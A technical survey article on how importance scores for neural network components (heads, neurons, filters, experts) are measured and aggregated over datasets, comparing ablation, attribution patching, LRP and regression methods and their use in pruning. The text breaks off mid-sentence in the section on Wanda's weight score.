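# Dataset-Wide Importance Scores for Neural Network Components and Their Use in Pruning and Replacement

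## What does it mean for part of a network to be important?

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A *component* is any part of this calculation that can be scored and switched off separately, from a single weight to a whole layer. A dataset-wide importance score (called a global attribution in some papers) is a single number measuring how much a component contributed to the network's output, or to its error, over a collection of inputs. Engineers use low scores to choose which components to delete or replace with something that needs less computation. Researchers use high scores to find the components that do a particular job. In both cases, "contributed" can refer to several quantities, which often differ.

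### Where the components sit

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length ranges from hundreds in a small model to tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks. Each block computes something from the vector at a token position and adds the result to that vector, so the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the components added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. A matrix called the unembedding then converts the final vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

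A block has two stages. In the attention stage several attention heads work in parallel: each takes information from the current and earlier token positions and adds it to the vector at the current one. The second stage is a feed-forward network, the MLP, which processes each position separately. If $x$ is the vector entering the block, then in the layout that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use,

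$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h} \text{head}_h, \qquad x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

(The equations omit a rescaling step, called normalisation, before each stage.) The MLP's output is also a sum, with one term from each neuron. A neuron computes a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so a large model has far more neurons than heads.

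A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP with many parallel MLPs, called experts, and a small network called the router chooses a few of them for each token. An average over all tokens therefore includes many tokens on which a given expert does nothing. Older image classifiers are mostly convolutional networks, where the usual component is a filter, a small pattern detector that the network slides across the image.

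### Switching a component off

Measuring importance requires a way to measure how well the network performs. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, so a model that gave every actual next token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. Lower perplexity is better. The inputs used to compute importance scores form the calibration set, which some papers call reference samples. This set is usually tiny compared with the training data.

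Ablation means overwriting a component's output while the network runs and leaving everything else in place. The choice of replacement matters, and Li and Janson (2024) describe the common options in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over the dataset, and resample ablation uses the component's output on another, randomly drawn input.

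All of these methods delete whatever the component computed about the present input, which is the effect one wants to measure. The substitute value can also mislead later components, either because it fits a different input or because it clashes with the rest of the residual stream in a way that never occurred in training. Li and Janson call this second kind of harm spoofing. They compared the damage from each method with the damage that remained under the best possible constant, using prompts that GPT-2 small (an early OpenAI language model) has to complete with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the remaining damage was 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation, 17.7% of the damage from resampling and 33.0% of the damage from using the mean. On that task, then, most of the damage from zero ablation came from inserting a zero, and only a small part came from losing information.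 A claim that a head matters because the model performed much worse without it should therefore state what replaced the head's output.

### Three meanings of "important"

One meaning is direct contribution to the output. Because the final vector is a sum, one can pass the part that a single head added through the unembedding alone and measure how much it raised or lowered a given token's logit. Researchers call this direct logit attribution. It takes little compute, but it leaves out everything that later components did with the head's output.

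Importance can also mean how much damage removing a component does, which is measured by ablating the component, running the network again, and comparing the results. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that ablation changes the residual stream itself, so it also removes the component's influence on every later layer. In causal analysis, a component's direct contribution is called its direct effect, its influence through later components is its indirect effect, and ablation measures the total effect.

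The last meaning is difficulty of replacement, the harm that remains when the best simpler substitute takes a component's place. A component can be essential and still easy to replace if it does the same thing on every input. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a few internal values in language models are far larger than the rest and barely vary. Fixing these values at their averages hardly changed perplexity or accuracy, so stored constants can replace them. The paper concludes that they act as "fixed but important biases" (a bias is a constant that a network adds whatever the input).

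*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of why language models write the wrong sign in mathematics, found that a head's direct contribution can differ greatly from the damage caused by ablating it. It measured how much each head directly added to the written sign's lead in the logits. In a Phi model, one head had the largest direct contribution of any component measured, including every MLP layer, at +2.89 on one set of problems and +3.99 on another. Ablating that head shifted the lead by only 0.46, and the effect disappeared on a second run. In a Gemma model, the late heads had a direct contribution of zero, but ablating them changed the lead because they acted through later MLPs. Pruning by direct contribution would therefore have kept a head that this behaviour barely depended on and removed heads that it did depend on.

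McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured the direct contribution of every attention and MLP layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model, and the effect of ablating each one, on prompts that call for a fact. For most prompts and layers, ablation gave the smaller number, even though it removes the direct contribution and may break later components as well. Outside the late layers, the two measures correlated poorly. Part of the reason was self-repair: ablating an attention layer caused a later attention layer to contribute more, which made up some of the difference. Some late MLPs, which normally counteract what the attention layers have added, also did so less after the ablation. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) demonstrates such cancellation in a four-layer transformer, where later components erase what earlier ones wrote. Direct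 attribution still counts the erased material, although it never reaches the output.

For deciding what to delete, the relevant meaning of importance is the damage that ablation causes, because ablation imitates deletion. But low damage can mean either that the component does little or that other components compensate for it. In the second case, the damage stays low only while those components remain in the network.

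### From one input to a dataset

All three quantities start as facts about single inputs. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, define component attribution in this way, as a score for each component on a given test input, where a component may be anything from a neuron to a whole subnetwork. Write $a_c(x)$ for this per-input attribution of component $c$ on input $x$. A dataset-wide score applies a combining rule $R$ to the values over a calibration set of $n$ inputs:

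$$S_c = R\big(a_c(x_1), \dots, a_c(x_n)\big).$$

The rule is most often the mean. The value of $a_c$ also depends on the choice of scoring target, which is the output, loss or set of tokens whose change one attributes. A head that helps only with dates will score high if the target is the digits of a year and low if it is the loss on ordinary prose.

Averaging a component's contribution over a dataset hides how that contribution is spread across tokens. Suppose the router sends one token in a hundred to a certain expert, which contributes 5 units on that token and nothing on the rest, for a mean of 0.05. A second expert that contributes 0.05 on every token gets the same score, though deleting the first would ruin a few outputs and deleting the second would make all of them slightly worse.

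People still infer from a low score that they can remove a component, or replace it with something that takes less compute, without much harm. For removal, this inference holds if the per-input score predicts the effect of ablation, the combining rule has not hidden rare but large contributions, the calibration set resembles the inputs the model will later receive, and components that can be removed individually can also be removed together. Replacement needs a separate argument, because even important activations can be replaceable. The massive activations are important, yet a constant can replace them.

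### Why people rely on low scores

The simplest reason to score a network's components is to make it smaller and faster. *Pruning by Explaining* (Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues, 2019) reports that VGG-16, a standard image classifier, has about 138 million parameters, takes up more than 500 megabytes of storage, and needs 15.5 billion arithmetic operations to label one picture. Some of that capacity may be unused after training, and some may serve outputs that a particular user never needs, as when someone wants only two of a network's ten categories. Pruning permanently removes components to save memory and computing time, and the fraction removed is called sparsity. One-shot pruning scores the network once, removes components, and does not retrain, so it depends most heavily on the scores. Ferrando and colleagues cite work from 2019 in which transformers lost a sizeable share of their attention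 heads without necessarily doing worse at their tasks.

Researchers who want to understand a model make the same inference when they remove whatever a task does not need and study what is left. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automates this with an algorithm that works backwards from the output, overwrites one connection at a time with its value on an altered prompt, and drops the connection if the model's predictions barely change. In one task, GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence about a war that began in 1517 by giving a later year. The algorithm kept 68 of the model's 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had already found by hand. For comparison, Conmy and colleagues also adapted a score originally designed for pruning heads, so the same score can be used for both compression and explanation.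 The standard of success differs, however, because a pruned model must still do everything its users want, while a subnetwork that completes years correctly explains something even if it can do nothing else.

A third motive is to remove unwanted behaviour. Zhang and colleagues list model editing among the applications of attribution. For this purpose, one would look for components that score high on the unwanted outputs and low on everything else. Relying on the low scores again assumes that a low-scoring component is safe to remove.

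### Early history

The inference is much older than the transformer. In 1988 Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error without it minus the error with it, and proposed trimming the least relevant units. Measuring this exactly took a full pass through the training set for every unit, so they estimated it from a derivative, the rate at which the error changes as the unit's output begins to be scaled down. One of their toy networks had to switch on when inputs A and B were both on or, as an exception, when all four inputs were off. Over 100 runs, the hidden unit for the rule had an average relevance of 1.49, and the unit for the exception had 0.17. Trimming the exception unit leaves a network that is right in 15 of 16 cases. Mozer and Smolensky counted this as a gain, since a simple rule now describes the network. The exception unit is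 also a clear example of a component that scores low but is necessary for some input.

A year later, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla scored single weights instead of units. They defined a weight's saliency as the change in the training objective caused by deleting it, and estimated it from second derivatives averaged over the training set. In a digit-recognition network with 2,578 free parameters, deleting weights by saliency raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights first. The sum of the individual saliencies also predicted the actual rise well for up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. Beyond that the prediction became inaccurate, partly because the method ignored interactions between the deleted weights. By retraining after the deletions, they could remove about 60% of the parameters with almost no loss of performance. In *Second order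 derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork (1992) accounted for the interactions and reported that earlier methods, including *Optimal Brain Damage*, "often remove the wrong weights".

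## How is a component's importance for a single input measured?

Every dataset-wide score starts from the per-input attribution $a_c(x)$, which can be measured in several ways. The most direct is to ablate the component and rerun the network, which is slow. Derivatives give a fast estimate of the same quantity. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the network's output among its components. Regression on random ablations estimates each component's contribution from runs in which many components are removed at once.

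### Direct ablation

The score is the loss on input $x$ with component $c$ ablated, minus the loss of the intact network:

$$a_c(x) = L(x;\, c \text{ ablated}) - L(x).$$

A positive value means that the network does worse without the component. The method needs one forward pass (a run from input to output) for the intact network and one more for each component. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so it needs 145 passes per input, which is manageable. But a single MLP layer of Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, has 14,336 neurons, so measuring all of them takes 14,337 passes per input.

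Ablation measures the exact effect of whatever the code switched off, which may not be the intended component. An attention stage places the outputs of its heads side by side in one long vector, then multiplies that vector by a matrix, the output projection, which mixes them. To ablate a head, the code must overwrite that head's slice of the vector before the multiplication. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, describes existing code that overwrote a slice of the same size after the multiplication, when every number in the slice already combined contributions from all the heads. Huang ran both versions on GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model had to finish a repeated sequence of four words. The head effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of 0.057 (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none), and the two versions shared none of their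 five most important heads.

A correct ablation can still be uninformative if the performance measure doesn't reflect its effect. GPT-2 small got 0% of Huang's arithmetic problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It got 99.5% of the copying problems right, but an ablation could make it much less confident without changing its top answer. The log-probability of the correct answer can change even when accuracy doesn't. Huang used log-probability to pick five heads on half of the copying examples, then tested them on the other half. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which reduces the probability by about a third, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads.

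It is less clear whether those five heads matter for copying in particular. Ablating them hurt copying more than arithmetic, but so did ablating about 8% of random sets of five heads, by at least as large a gap, and 27% in a bigger rerun. Part of a large ablation score may therefore reflect general disruption.

### First-order scores

Derivatives let us estimate from a single run the effect of ablating each component. Let $z$ be a component's output, and multiply it by a number $m$, called a mask. At $m = 1$ the network runs normally, and at $m = 0$ the component is zero-ablated. The loss is then a function of the mask, $L(m)$, and the effect of ablating the component is $L(0) - L(1)$.

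Instead of running the network at $m = 0$, we can take the slope of the loss at $m = 1$ and pretend that the curve is a straight line all the way down to zero:

$$L(0) \approx L(1) + (0-1)\,L'(1), \qquad\text{so}\qquad L(0) - L(1) \approx -L'(1).$$

The mask acts on the loss only through the product $mz$, so by the chain rule $L'(1) = z \cdot \partial L/\partial z$. The estimate is therefore

$$\hat a_c(x) = -\,z \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}.$$

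However many components there are, one forward pass gives $z$ for all of them, and one backward pass gives all the derivatives. The backward pass is the same calculation that training uses to work back from the loss to the weights. Mozer and Smolensky used this same derivative in 1988.

The straight-line estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the loss depends on the mask as $L(m) = (1-m)^2$. The loss is 0 for the intact network ($m = 1$) and 1 for the ablated one ($m = 0$), so removing the component raises the loss by 1. But the slope, $-2(1-m)$, is zero at $m = 1$, so the estimated increase is zero. The intact network is at a minimum of the loss, where a very small change in the mask has almost no effect even though a large change has a big one.

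Conmy and colleagues had recommended scoring a circuit by the KL divergence, which measures how far the altered model's predictions are from those of the intact model. It is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so the intact model is always at a minimum. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that every gradient is zero at that point. A first-order score would therefore be zero for every component in the network. They used other measures instead, such as the difference between two logits.

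Including the second derivative corrects the estimate in the toy example. The second derivative of $(1-m)^2$ is 2, and adding half of it to the first-order estimate gives the correct value of 1. Le Cun and colleagues scored weights by second derivatives in *Optimal Brain Damage*, but these take more computation than first derivatives.

*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) tested how straight the curve is in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, as the model worked through eight school-level maths problems. The component was the residual stream vector at one token and one block. The experiment shrank that vector by a fraction $\varepsilon$ and compared the drop in the answer's log-probability with $\varepsilon$ times the slope. Among the quarter of positions with the largest effects, the median drop was within about 10% of the straight line. This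 is encouraging for the typical component, but individual components could still have large errors. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) proves that mask scores and ablation scores must be close, but only by assuming that the network responds almost linearly to the change.

### Attribution patching

The mask estimates zero ablation, but the same derivative can estimate the effect of any other substitute. If $z'$ is the component's output on a different prompt, or its average over a dataset, then

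$$\hat a_c(x) = (z' - z)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}.$$

Researchers call this attribution patching. It takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. Setting $z' = 0$ gives the mask score. The exact version, activation patching, inserts $z'$ and runs the network again.

Syed and colleagues applied the formula to the connections between components and checked it against activation patching in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates matched the exact effects poorly, accounting for 27% of their variation ($R^2 = 0.27$) and overstating them by a factor of about two. When they moved an activation gradually from $z$ to $z'$, the effect in the worst cases changed quickly at first and then flattened, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated it. The estimates were still accurate enough to pick out a few large effects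 among thousands of small ones. Keeping the connections with the highest estimates recovered circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand, and on two of three tasks it did so better than the slower algorithm of Conmy and colleagues.

Attribution patching is also vulnerable to the kind of coding mistake Huang found in ablation. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) estimated the effect of mean-ablating each of a model's 1,600 heads, then measured all the effects exactly for ten of the model's decisions. The first version of the code cut the backward pass at every layer, so each derivative captured only the head's direct effect. The estimates from that version had a correlation of 0.36 with the exact effects, compared with 0.84 when the backward pass was left intact.

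### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the output that the network produced, whereas a gradient describes what a very small change would do. LRP starts with the value of one output, such as the logit for "cat". This value is called relevance, and LRP passes it back through the network one layer at a time until every component has a share.

Take a neuron $j$ whose relevance is $R_j$. Each neuron $i$ in the layer below sent it a contribution $z_{ij}$, which is the activation of $i$ multiplied by the weight between them, and these contributions add up to $z_j$. Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, give the redistribution rule as

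$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}.$$

Suppose two neurons contribute 4 and −1 to a third neuron, which has a relevance of 3. Since the contributions add up to 3, the first neuron receives $\tfrac{4}{3} \times 3 = 4$ and the second receives $\tfrac{-1}{3} \times 3 = -1$. These shares add up to the third neuron's relevance, a property called conservation.

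In this example, LRP agrees exactly with ablation. Removing the first contribution lowers the upper neuron's sum by 4, from 3 to −1, and removing the second raises it by 1, from 3 to 4. The two methods agree because the step consists only of addition and the relevance equals the sum. If either condition fails, they can disagree. For example, if the contributions were 4 and −3.9 and the relevance were still 3, the shares would be 120 and −117, which still add up to 3 but are not sensible measures of importance.

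Ignoring negative contributions, as Yeom and colleagues did for image classifiers, avoids such extreme values. In the first example, the neuron that contributed 4 would then receive all 3 units of relevance and the other neuron would receive none, even though removing it raises the sum by a third. Yeom and colleagues preferred this variant partly because its scores change less abruptly than gradients do when the calibration set changes. They scored a whole filter by adding up the relevance inside it.

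LRP needs one forward and one backward pass, like the gradient methods, and Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues use it to score anything from an attention head to a single weight. The main difficulty is that, besides adding, a transformer rescales vectors, multiplies activations together and applies nonlinear functions, and each of these operations needs its own redistribution rule. These rules usually treat part of the operation as a constant. For example, normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its spread, and the rule holds that measure fixed so that the step becomes linear.

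*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) combined such rules with attribution patching. It kept the difference $z' - z$ but replaced the gradient with the coefficient that LRP assigns to the component. The paper compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 prompt pairs for the two-name task that Li and Janson used. The table gives the correlations with the exact effects for five of the eight models.

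| Model | Attention, gradient | Attention, LRP | MLP, gradient | MLP, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

The improvement is largest for the MLPs of the GPT-2 models, where the gradient was close to useless. For attention outputs, the gradient was often already good, and in GPT-2 small it was slightly better than LRP. The result for Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the comparison, is worrying because LRP helped but reached only 0.622 at best. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that LRP, unlike the gradient, requires someone to choose suitable rules for each kind of model.

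### Regression on random ablations

Direct ablation removes one component from an otherwise intact network, but pruning removes many. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) therefore introduces COAR (component attribution via regression), which estimates each component's contribution from runs in which a random subset of components is removed.

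For one input $x$, COAR picks a random subset of the components, say 5% of them, sets their weights to zero, runs the network and records the output. It repeats this many thousands of times with new subsets. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from the list of components still present:

$$f(x;\, C') \approx b + \sum_{i \notin C'} w_i,$$

where $C'$ is the ablated subset and $b$ is a constant. The fit is ordinary least squares, and the coefficient $w_i$ is the attribution of component $i$. In the experiments on image classifiers, the output $f$ was the margin, meaning the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong ones.

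COAR needs no backward pass, but it needs many forward passes. Shah and colleagues used 50,000 ablations for a ResNet-18 with 2,306 filters, trained on CIFAR-10 images, 100,000 for a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters, and 200,000 for a vision transformer divided into 82,944 rows of weights. For the ResNet-50, this is more than four times the number of passes needed to ablate every filter once.

To test the coefficients, they ablated new random subsets and checked how well the sum of the coefficients predicted the margin. They compared COAR with four baselines. The first, leave-one-out, ablates each component by itself. The second is a first-order estimate of leave-one-out, computed from the gradient with respect to the component's weights. The other two, neuron conductance and internal influence, adapt integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the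 real one.

With 5% of the ResNet-50's filters ablated, COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true margins, compared with 0.34 for leave-one-out, the best baseline. COAR also beat the baselines on the other two networks, and it stayed ahead when Shah and colleagues gave it two to five times fewer ablations. On CIFAR-10, COAR was fitted to ablations of 10% of the filters. Its correlation fell only slightly with larger test subsets, from 0.74 at 10% to 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%.

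The comparison somewhat favours COAR, because the test ablations were of the same kind as those it had learned from. Leave-one-out gives the exact effect of removing a single filter, but it scores low here because components interact, so adding up the effects of single removals poorly predicts the effect of a joint removal. A COAR coefficient describes a component's average contribution when other components are already ablated. This makes it more useful than leave-one-out for someone who plans to remove a twentieth of the network, but less useful for someone who plans to remove one filter.

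The coefficients were accurate enough to guide small edits. To make the ResNet-50 forget the class "chain-link fence", Shah and colleagues ablated eight filters whose coefficients were much higher on pictures of such fences than on other pictures. This cut accuracy on the class from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy intact. They also trained a ResNet-18 on images in which pictures of aeroplanes often contained a small blue square, so adding the square to other pictures lowered the network's accuracy to 37%. Ablating 25 filters brought it back up to 84%.

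COAR becomes unreliable when there are too few ablations to separate the components. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) applied the same idea to the 1,152 attention heads of a language model but used only 200 random ablations, each covering about 5% of the heads. Ordinary least squares has no unique solution when there are fewer measurements than unknowns, so the paper used the Lasso, which pushes most coefficients to zero. It also measured accuracy on 100 examples, so accuracy could change only in steps of one percentage point. The paper describes its linear model as a "ranking heuristic", and the coefficients should not be read as the size of each head's effect.

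### How well do the cheap estimates agree with ablation?

Most comparisons concern attribution patching, and their results vary widely between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and exact effects in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Someone who validated the method on GR00T N1.7 and then used it on π0.5 would have ranked π0.5's layers almost at random.

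Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, explain where the error comes from. If $\delta = z' - z$ is the change in the activation, the true effect is

$$L(z + \delta) - L(z) = \delta \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial z} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. One might expect the missing curvature to come from the component itself, for instance from the curved activation function of a neuron, but Zhang and Wang found that most of it comes from the rest of the network. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This is bad news for cheap repairs, since looking at the component alone reveals little about how wrong its estimate is.

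For the five components with the largest true effects, the error ranged from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects across 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. Adding the second, quadratic term requires an extra backward pass for each component. In the best case, this reduced the error from 7.4% to 0.6%. On tasks that require recalling a fact, the error stayed above 35% in every model. In Pythia-410M, a small research model, the correction raised the error from 22% to 47% on the task with two names, because the substituted activation was too far from the original for a quadratic curve to fit.

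For pruning, the main concern is that a component with a large effect may receive a low estimate. Zhang and Wang give an example from GPT-2. A head in layer 4 that helps detect repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching understated it by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th.

Agreement also tends to be better at the top of a ranking than overall. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared attribution patching with exact patching on the heads of Llama-3.1-70B. The two methods agreed on 95% of the top 20 heads and 91% of the top 150. Their ordinary correlation, which the largest effects dominate, was 0.983, but their rank correlation, which weights every position equally, was only 0.60. Much of that disagreement may be harmless, because if many heads have effects near zero, their order hardly matters. But pruning removes heads from the bottom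 of the ranking, and good agreement on the top heads does not show that all the bottom ones are safe to delete.

Gradient estimates seem to be less accurate for smaller components, such as neurons. *Weight Patching* (2026), which swaps a component's weights instead of its activations, compared the top 1,000 neurons ranked by a gradient estimate with the top 1,000 ranked by exact intervention. The two sets overlapped less in larger models than in one with 3 billion parameters. The paper uses the gradient to narrow down the candidates and exact intervention to confirm them.

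The newest comparison, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), suggests that a limited number of exact measurements can substantially improve the estimates from attribution patching. It found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in GPT-2. Within a single prompt, the errors of many components had the same sign, so the estimates were mostly too high or mostly too low. The paper's method measures 256 neurons per layer exactly. Some of these are sampled across the range from the smallest estimates to the largest, and their median error is used to correct the estimates for all unmeasured neurons. The remaining measurements go to the neurons with the largest estimates.

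On Gemma-2-9B this left 17% to 26% less error than using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. The sample had to be spread out, because the error almost doubled on two of the three tasks when Zhang, Zheng and Wang took the correction from the neurons with the largest estimates instead. The number of checks needed also depends heavily on the task. Checking only the largest estimates brought the total error down to 1% of the total effect with 32 neurons per layer when the model had to match a verb to its subject, but with 5,664 when it had to recall facts.

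Such errors often do not cancel out over a dataset, because the estimates for a given component tend to err in the same direction across prompts. Averaging over more prompts then does not reduce the bias. In tests on the attention heads of two Qwen models, Zhang, Zheng and Wang learned each head's typical error from exact measurements on one set of prompts and subtracted it from the average on another. This removed 75% to 79% of the error in the averages on factual prompts, but on the task with two names it raised the error by 52% in one of the models. The error probably rose because they had measured each head exactly only on prompts where its estimate was large, and its errors on those prompts did not represent the rest.

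## How are scores for single inputs combined into one score for a dataset?

Even when every per-input attribution is exact, the rule that combines them can decide which component ranks last. Five rules are common. Write $n$ for the number of calibration inputs and $U_c$ for the set of inputs that use component $c$:

- the signed mean, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_c(x_i)$
- the mean absolute value, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |a_c(x_i)|$
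- the maximum, $\max_i |a_c(x_i)|$
- the sum, $\sum_i a_c(x_i)$, with or without absolute values
- the mean over only the inputs that use the component, $\frac{1}{|U_c|}\sum_{x \in U_c} a_c(x)$

Dividing a sum by $n$ never changes a ranking, because $n$ is the same for every component, but dividing by $|U_c|$ can. The choice of divisor matters mainly for experts, since the router skips each expert on most tokens. In an ordinary network every component runs on every input, so $U_c$ is the whole calibration set.

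### Three components and ten inputs

Suppose the attribution is the exact rise in loss from ablating a component. Removing A raises the loss by 0.1 on each of ten inputs. Removing B raises it by 0.9 on one input and doesn't change it on the other nine. Removing C raises it by 1 on five inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other five.

| Component | Signed mean | Mean absolute value | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
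| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Discarded | C | B | A |

Someone who has to delete one component would therefore delete C, B or A depending on the rule, from exactly the same measurements.

The signed mean is the easiest of the three to interpret because it equals the change in average loss from removing that component alone. Removing C leaves the average loss unchanged, but it changes the network's behaviour on every input, for the worse on half of them. C is therefore the right component to delete if only the average loss matters, but the last one to delete if the pruned network has to behave like the original.

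The signed mean has a further problem when first-order estimates replace exact ablation. Multiplying a head's output by a mask $m$ has the same effect as multiplying its output weights by $m$. Training has already adjusted those weights to lower the average loss, so near the end of training the slope of the loss with respect to $m$, averaged over the training data, should be close to zero for every head, important or not. These averages are never all exactly zero in a real network, and a calibration set differs from the training data, but the signed mean of the slopes can still be mostly noise.

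Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, avoided this by taking the absolute value on each input before averaging. Their score for head $h$, with output $z_h$, is

$$I_h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\, z_h \cdot \frac{\partial L(x_i)}{\partial z_h}\right|.$$

They call the absolute value "crucial" because large positive and negative contributions would otherwise cancel. They also tried removing heads in order of how much overall performance dropped when each was ablated alone, which is a signed measure. The order given by $I_h$ was faster to compute and produced better pruned models. The two methods also differ in other ways, including the measure of performance, so the absolute value may explain only part of the improvement.

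Taking the absolute value can give harmful components high scores, so that pruning keeps them. In the encoder of the translation model that Michel and colleagues studied, ablating a single head significantly changed translation quality for only eight of the 96 heads, and for four of those eight the translations improved. A signed score would rank such heads first for removal.

Adding up signed scores can suit a narrow task with known answers. Yang, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning*, scored the neurons of T5, a Google language model, by their first-order contribution to the probability of the correct label and added up the signed values over the dataset. A neuron that tends to lower the probability of the right answer gets a negative score and is pruned early. When no labels were available, Yang and colleagues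 scored each neuron against every candidate label and added up the absolute values instead. Signed values would almost cancel in a choice between "positive" and "negative", because whatever raises the probability of one label lowers that of the other.

It also matters whether one takes absolute values per token or per passage. The loss on a passage is an average over its tokens, so a head that helps on half of the tokens in every passage and hurts equally on the other half has an attribution near zero on each passage. Taking absolute values afterwards can't recover the cancelled contributions.

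The maximum avoids cancellation and also keeps B, but it discards nine of the ten measurements. One mislabelled or garbled calibration input can prevent a component from being deleted. The score also tends to rise as the calibration set grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain an extreme value.

### Comparing scores from different layers

Combined scores may not be comparable across layers. Gradients and activations can be several times larger in one layer than in another for reasons that have little to do with importance, so pruning by a single ranking of the whole network might remove every component from one layer and none from the others.

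Michel and colleagues dealt with this by dividing each head's score by the $\ell_2$ norm of the scores in its layer (the square root of the sum of their squares). Suppose two heads in one layer score 3 and 4, and two heads in another score 0.3 and 0.4. The norms are 5 and 0.5, so both layers end up with scores of 0.6 and 0.8. This is an improvement if the tenfold gap came only from the scale of the gradients, but it removes real information if the second layer matters ten times less.

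Yang and colleagues used a stricter method with the same aim. They ranked components within each layer and removed the same fraction from every layer. This guarantees that no layer is removed entirely, but it also forces cuts in layers where every component is needed.

Some scores are already on the same scale in every layer. In *SEER-MoE*, Muzio, Sun and He (2024) scored experts in Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model from Mistral, partly by counting how many tokens the router sent to each one. Every layer has eight experts and sends each token to two of them, so the counts in every layer add up to twice the number of tokens, and all the experts can be ranked in one list. With their best counting method, removing experts using this list lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, by 3.85 percentage points, while removing the same number from each layer lowered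 it by 12.80. The single list also did better in their two other comparisons. When scores are already comparable across layers, removing equal numbers from each layer can therefore reduce performance more than necessary.

### Wanda's weight score

*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), introduces Wanda, a score for single weights that includes its own rule for combining inputs. The older method, deleting the smallest weights, works badly in large language models because a few of their internal features are about 100 times larger than the rest. For example, a neuron might compute $y = 0.5\,x_1 + 2\,x_2$, where $x_1$ is usually around 100 and $x_2$ around 1. Deleting the smaller weight changes $y$ by about 50, but deleting the larger one changes it by only about 2.

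Wanda therefore multiplies the size of a weight by the size of its input. If $W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to output $i$, and $X_j$ is the list of values that input $j$ took on all the calibration tokens, the score is

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot \lVert X_j\rVert_2 .$$

The second factor is a norm over calibration tokens, and one can read the whole formula as a per-token ablation effect followed by a combining rule. On token $t$, deleting the weight changes the neuron's output by $W_{ij}x_{tj}$. Squaring these changes, adding them up over all tokens and taking the square root gives

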